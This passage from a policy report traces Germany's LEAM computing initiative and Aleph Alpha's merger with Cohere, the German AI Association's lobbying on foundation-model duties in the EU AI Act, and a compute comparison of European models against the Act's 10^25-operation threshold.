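For a short time, Aleph Alpha's Luminous served as the government's proof that alternatives existed. Late in 2023 the company announced more than $500 million from the Schwarz Group (the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl), Bosch, SAP and others, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Part of the sum was research, business and licensing commitments. In September 2024 the company stopped competing to build ever larger language models and turned to PhariaAI, a platform that also lets customers use other developers' models. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, an early supporter of LEAM, said that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business.

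LEAM's supporters can take this as proof that the market won't produce such models without public money, but it is equally a reason to worry that publicly funded models might have few customers.

Andrulis lost his post as chief executive in October 2025 and had left Aleph Alpha by early 2026. In April, Cohere, a larger Canadian company, agreed to take over Aleph Alpha in a deal that valued the combined firm at about $20 billion. The Schwarz Group is leading a $600 million investment. Cohere (2026) announced the signed agreement on 16 September. Soltys (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the combined firm will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin.

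Aleph Alpha has gone back to making models. Its new language model, Kolibri, is for public authorities and industry, reasons in German and runs on infrastructure the customer controls, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). The company employs about 200 experts in Germany. The German government supports the takeover and plans to be a major customer, which fits its view that sovereignty does not mean self-sufficiency but fits less well with a campaign for European models.

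### LEAM without its computer

LEAM itself shrank and changed its purpose. *Ein KI-Ökosystem für Deutschlands Wettbewerbsfähigkeit*, a joint paper by eco and the association, set out a budget of €150 million over four years, compared with €380 million in the study. Ninety per cent would come from public funds for the Rhineland's lignite-mining district, which needs new industries as coal mining ends. A company called LEAM GmbH, in Hürth near Cologne, would buy computing capacity instead of owning a machine. It would also improve existing European models, run pilot projects of six to twelve months with companies, and set up a Center for Sovereign AI (CESAI) to coordinate the work.

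The two associations still believed that foundation models needed thousands of servers and that specialised models needed 16 to 64 each. The SOOFI consortium later trained its foundation model on 64 servers.

In July 2025 the two associations announced a "start signal". According to eco's *Start Signal for LEAM in the Rhenish Mining Area* (2025), they could now apply to STARK, a federal programme for coal regions, and planned on about €130 million of public money plus private capital. Public funding would cover up to 99% of the development costs of individual models. It is unclear whether LEAM GmbH received the money. CESAI has a managing director, Bienert. TU Darmstadt describes CESAI as a centre "at the German AI Association", which sounds more like a unit of the association than the large innovation cluster planned for Hürth.

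### What can be traced to LEAM

The ministries' 2024 paper contains the clearest official evidence of the study's influence. The ministries used the study's estimates of training time and machine size to show that demand for computing would grow, but they chose to expand existing centres instead of adopting LEAM's solution.

The study came too late to have prompted JUPITER or the four service centres, although the campaign had begun before either. EuroHPC's new access rules apply throughout the EU, and the ministries explained them without mentioning LEAM. Telekom built its cloud as a business, and SOOFI was one of its first big users.

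SOOFI has much closer ties to the campaign. Four of the nine organisations behind the feasibility study belong to SOOFI's consortium: the association, DFKI, Fraunhofer IAIS and Merantix Momentum. eco and the association had also made a European foundation model the first of three stages of the strategy in their joint paper, ahead of CESAI. The campaign's organisers therefore shaped the project. It is less clear whether the economics ministry would have funded something similar without them, since it was already paying Fraunhofer and its partners to develop open models under OpenGPT-X before the study appeared.

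## The association's position on foundation models in the EU AI Act

While the KI Bundesverband (German AI Association) campaigned for public money to build foundation models, it also lobbied on the EU's AI Act, which would regulate them. It lobbied under its own name rather than LEAM's. Its position changed over the years, partly because a few of its members built foundation models while many more built products on models made by others.

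### Why foundation models did not fit the first draft

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law that sorts AI systems by their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. Some other uses require only openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most uses carry no special duties.

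This works when the maker knows what a product is for. But one company may use a foundation model to write advertisements while another uses it to screen applicants. The 2021 draft had no rules for such models. As Mozilla (2022) pointed out, anyone who fine-tuned a model or adapted it to a specific purpose would have taken on all the duties of its provider. This would have applied to many of the companies LEAM hoped to serve.

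The EU's two lawmaking bodies filled the gap differently, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The Council, which represents the member states, proposed duties for general-purpose AI that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Under its Czech presidency, it extended these duties to include all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed Article 28b, which listed duties for every foundation model, whatever its use.

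### What the association wanted before the final negotiations

In March 2021, a month before the Commission's draft, KI Bundesverband wanted lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI rather than pass a general AI law. Its *Neun-Punkte-Plan zur Regulierung der KI in der EU* (2021) called such a law unworkable because nobody could define AI clearly or tell whether a program contained it without reading the code. The association wanted existing rules for cars, medicine and aviation to apply wherever possible. It also asked lawmakers to spare small firms, noting that Google and Facebook had gained market share after the EU's data protection law because they could comply more easily. The plan did not yet address foundation models or open source.

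In February 2022 the German AI Association urged Parliament to move quickly on the AI Act. In September its managing director, Daniel Abbou, asked in a written statement to the Bundestag for a narrower definition of AI, a narrower high-risk category and lower assessment costs for small firms (Abbou 2022, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Daniel Abbou*). He did not raise general-purpose AI, although LEAM had published its concept paper in June and the Council was already working on rules for such systems.

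By March 2023, ChatGPT had made foundation models the most disputed part of the law. In its *Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2023), the German AI Association asked Parliament to exclude general-purpose AI and large language models from the law, or at least not to class them all as high-risk. It feared that European developers would fall behind American and Chinese ones, and wanted the law to protect European investment in language models.

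In July it still objected to the plans of both Council and Parliament, but it no longer asked for exclusion. The German AI Association's *Towards the finish line* (2023) contained its own list of duties for developers:

- reasonable transparency and data governance
- standard tests that a certification authority would design and supervise
- documentation of training data and safety measures, which authorities could demand
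- disclaimers
- documented cybersecurity tests

Under the association's proposal, a company that used a foundation model would have high-risk duties only if it deliberately chose a high-risk use. Developers who gave away open-source components would not be liable for other people's commercial use of them. For small firms, the association wanted duties in proportion to their size and an EU investment plan to help them comply. Bienert argued in the foreword that the American and Chinese giants would cope with any regulation and even ask for more, because it kept competitors out.

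### Who can test and repair a model

The association's July paper included statements from its members, whose concerns differed. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha called Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He argued that a developer cannot reduce risks, assess bias or prevent unlawful content without knowing what customers will do with the model. He also argued that energy use depends on the customers' machines and that copyright law around the world is too complex to comply with. These were Aleph Alpha's demands, though the association shared the main one. They are evidence of what the company wanted from lawmakers, but not of how much it influenced the German government.

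Sina Youn of super.ai, a firm that extracts data from documents partly with OpenAI's GPT-4, worried about depending on OpenAI. The firm could only hope that OpenAI would comply with the law in time. Youn asked whether the firm would have to stop using the model if it suspected that OpenAI had not complied, and who would be liable.

At a Bundestag hearing in May, Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, had already used this dependence as an argument for regulating models. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, Muller (2023) reviewed the draft's high-risk requirements and found only a few that a developer would struggle to meet without knowing the final use. Only the developer could meet several others, because they had to be built into the model. If the law put these duties on downstream firms, small companies would face work that was too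 expensive or even technically impossible. They would then use fewer models or depend fully on the developers' help. Muller also warned that a fault in one widely used model could spread to many products.

Muller answered Andrulis's objection with a concept from product safety law, "reasonably foreseeable use". If a developer can foresee that customers will use a model for high-risk purposes, the model should meet the high-risk requirements. But almost any high-risk use of a general language model is foreseeable, so this test would exempt hardly anyone. Muller accepted that such models might always have to comply, even when customers used them for harmless tasks, and expected better models as a result. Her argument has a serious gap for small developers with few customers, because she had not examined whether the requirements were achievable at all.

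Andrulis's objection also has a gap. A developer can't know whether a bias in the training data will matter for a particular customer, but it can examine the data and report what it finds, which the customer often can't do. With an open model, a downstream firm can run its own tests and retrain the model, so the claim that downstream firms are helpless applies mainly to models behind an interface. The firm still depends on the developer to learn what was in the training data, unless the developer has published it. This suggests that developers should test and document the model, and downstream firms should assess their own use of it.

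### The dispute of November 2023

In the autumn, the Spanish presidency of the Council proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models and, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, wanted to abolish exemptions for open-source models. Negotiations reached deadlock on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models, as Bareis (2023) recounted in an essay about "BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act".

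Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They argued that the risks lay in the applications, not the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Mangin's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, thought that leaving the matter to a future AI body and to later implementing rules might break the deadlock, but he did not want that outcome.

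In its response of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023) agreed with the three governments that the law should focus on applications, and it opposed singling out models by the amount of computing used to train them. It thought existing law already dealt with copyright. But it wanted binding minimum duties for a clearly defined set of developers, above all to give downstream firms enough documentation to comply with the law and manage their liability.

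The association's reasons were commercial. Most companies that use foundation models are small, and without documentation they would face liability they could not control. They would then buy fewer models, which would also hurt European developers. The richest developers could promise to cover their customers' legal risks, but smaller rivals could not afford to. The association had warned in July that heavy rules would protect the American giants, and it now saw that very light rules could also protect them. It now agreed with much of Muller's conclusion, but not with her high-risk requirements for the models themselves.

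The statement did not mention open source, which was surprising because the Spanish proposal would have affected the kind of model that LEAM wanted to publish.

### What the final Act requires

The negotiators reached a deal in December. In the final Act, foundation models come under the heading of "general-purpose AI models", and anyone who places one on the EU market must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
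- give downstream firms the information they need to understand the model and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The first two duties don't apply to a model under a free and open-source licence if its parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public. This exception doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attacks. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of business users.

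KI Bundesverband's *EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed the deal on the Act because it promised legal certainty. The association still doubted the computing threshold, since developers were moving towards smaller models, and found the additional criteria too vague to be predictable. It also regretted that the law included no commitment to fund AI research and development. When Germany's approval was in doubt in January 2024, the KI Bundesverband (2024) warned that letting the Act fail might do more damage than passing it. After the final vote in May, KI Bundesverband's *Annahme des AI Acts durch den Rat der Europäischen Union* (2024) called for the Act to be applied uniformly across the EU.

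The open-source exception helps developers of the models LEAM wanted, but it frees them from the duty the association had cared about most in November. A firm that builds a high-risk product on an exempt model has no right under that provision to documentation from the developer. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), which drew on interviews with companies, found that downstream providers struggled to get compliance information, especially for open-source models. It also concluded that companies had more trouble with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act itself. Robert Kilian sits on the association's board, so this conclusion is a notable departure from its warnings of 2023.

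### How far European models are from the threshold

A rule of thumb for the number of training operations is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the model. For a mixture of experts such as Soofi S, the formula includes only the parameters active for each token.

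| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Soofi S | 3.2 billion | 27 trillion | 5.2 × 10²³ | 5% |
| Dense model | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about 100% |
| Dense model with as much text as Soofi S | 100 billion | 27 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | about 160% |

Training GPT-3, the feasibility study's reference model, took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/32 of the threshold. LEAM's computer would therefore have needed as long as 32 such training runs to reach the threshold. Based on the study's two estimates of training time, that would have taken between about seven months and two and a half years with the whole machine working on one model.

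The extra duties would probably not have applied to the models LEAM was likely to train at first, and they don't apply to Soofi S unless the Commission classifies it separately. If the consortium releases Soofi S under a licence that meets the exception, it will need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. It has already disclosed its data. These requirements are much lighter than those of Article 28b, which would have covered every foundation model and was what the association mainly objected to in July 2023.

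The threshold could still matter for a more ambitious project. If the SOOFI consortium had built its planned 100-billion-parameter model as a dense one and trained it on as much text as Soofi S, the model would have been well above the threshold. A mixture of experts with 10 billion active parameters would have reached about a sixth of it. European developers would therefore face the extra duties mainly if they caught up with the largest laboratories, and by then they would have far more money for compliance.

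### The code of practice, enforcement and the digital omnibus

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants helped to develop it. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, but Taylor Wessing (2025) cautioned that it is not a "safe harbour". The three governments had also wanted codes in November 2023, but the Act's duties apply even to developers who don't sign this one.

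Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later for new models, and will gain it in August 2027 for models that were already on the market.

In March 2026 the German AI Association (2026) supported codes of practice in general, because companies can help keep them technically realistic. It wanted the Commission to publish substantive assessments of the codes and to work with companies instead of acting as a gatekeeper. It also asked that companies be given time to correct a first violation made in good faith before facing a fine.

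The association made this statement in response to the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The package would delay the duties for high-risk systems and make compliance easier for small and medium-sized firms and those that had just outgrown that category. KI Bundesverband welcomed the proposal the same day as a first step, in *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025). By March 2026 it was objecting that the start of the delayed duties would depend on a Commission decision that companies could not predict. It wanted fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, with an automatic extension if the technical standards were late. Final negotiations began in April 2026, and the Council's Cypriot presidency was aiming for agreement by May, according to MyBusinessFuture's *EU Digital Omnibus in Trilogue* (2026).

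The association also asked lawmakers to delete the 10²⁵ threshold and judge systemic risk by a model's capabilities and reach, with regularly updated guidance from the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. It argued that efficient models can now match much larger ones, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of risk. That is a sound objection to the threshold as a measure of risk, but the threshold is also the clearest protection smaller European developers have. Without it, they would depend more on the Commission's judgement, which the association did not want to rely on for the deadlines.
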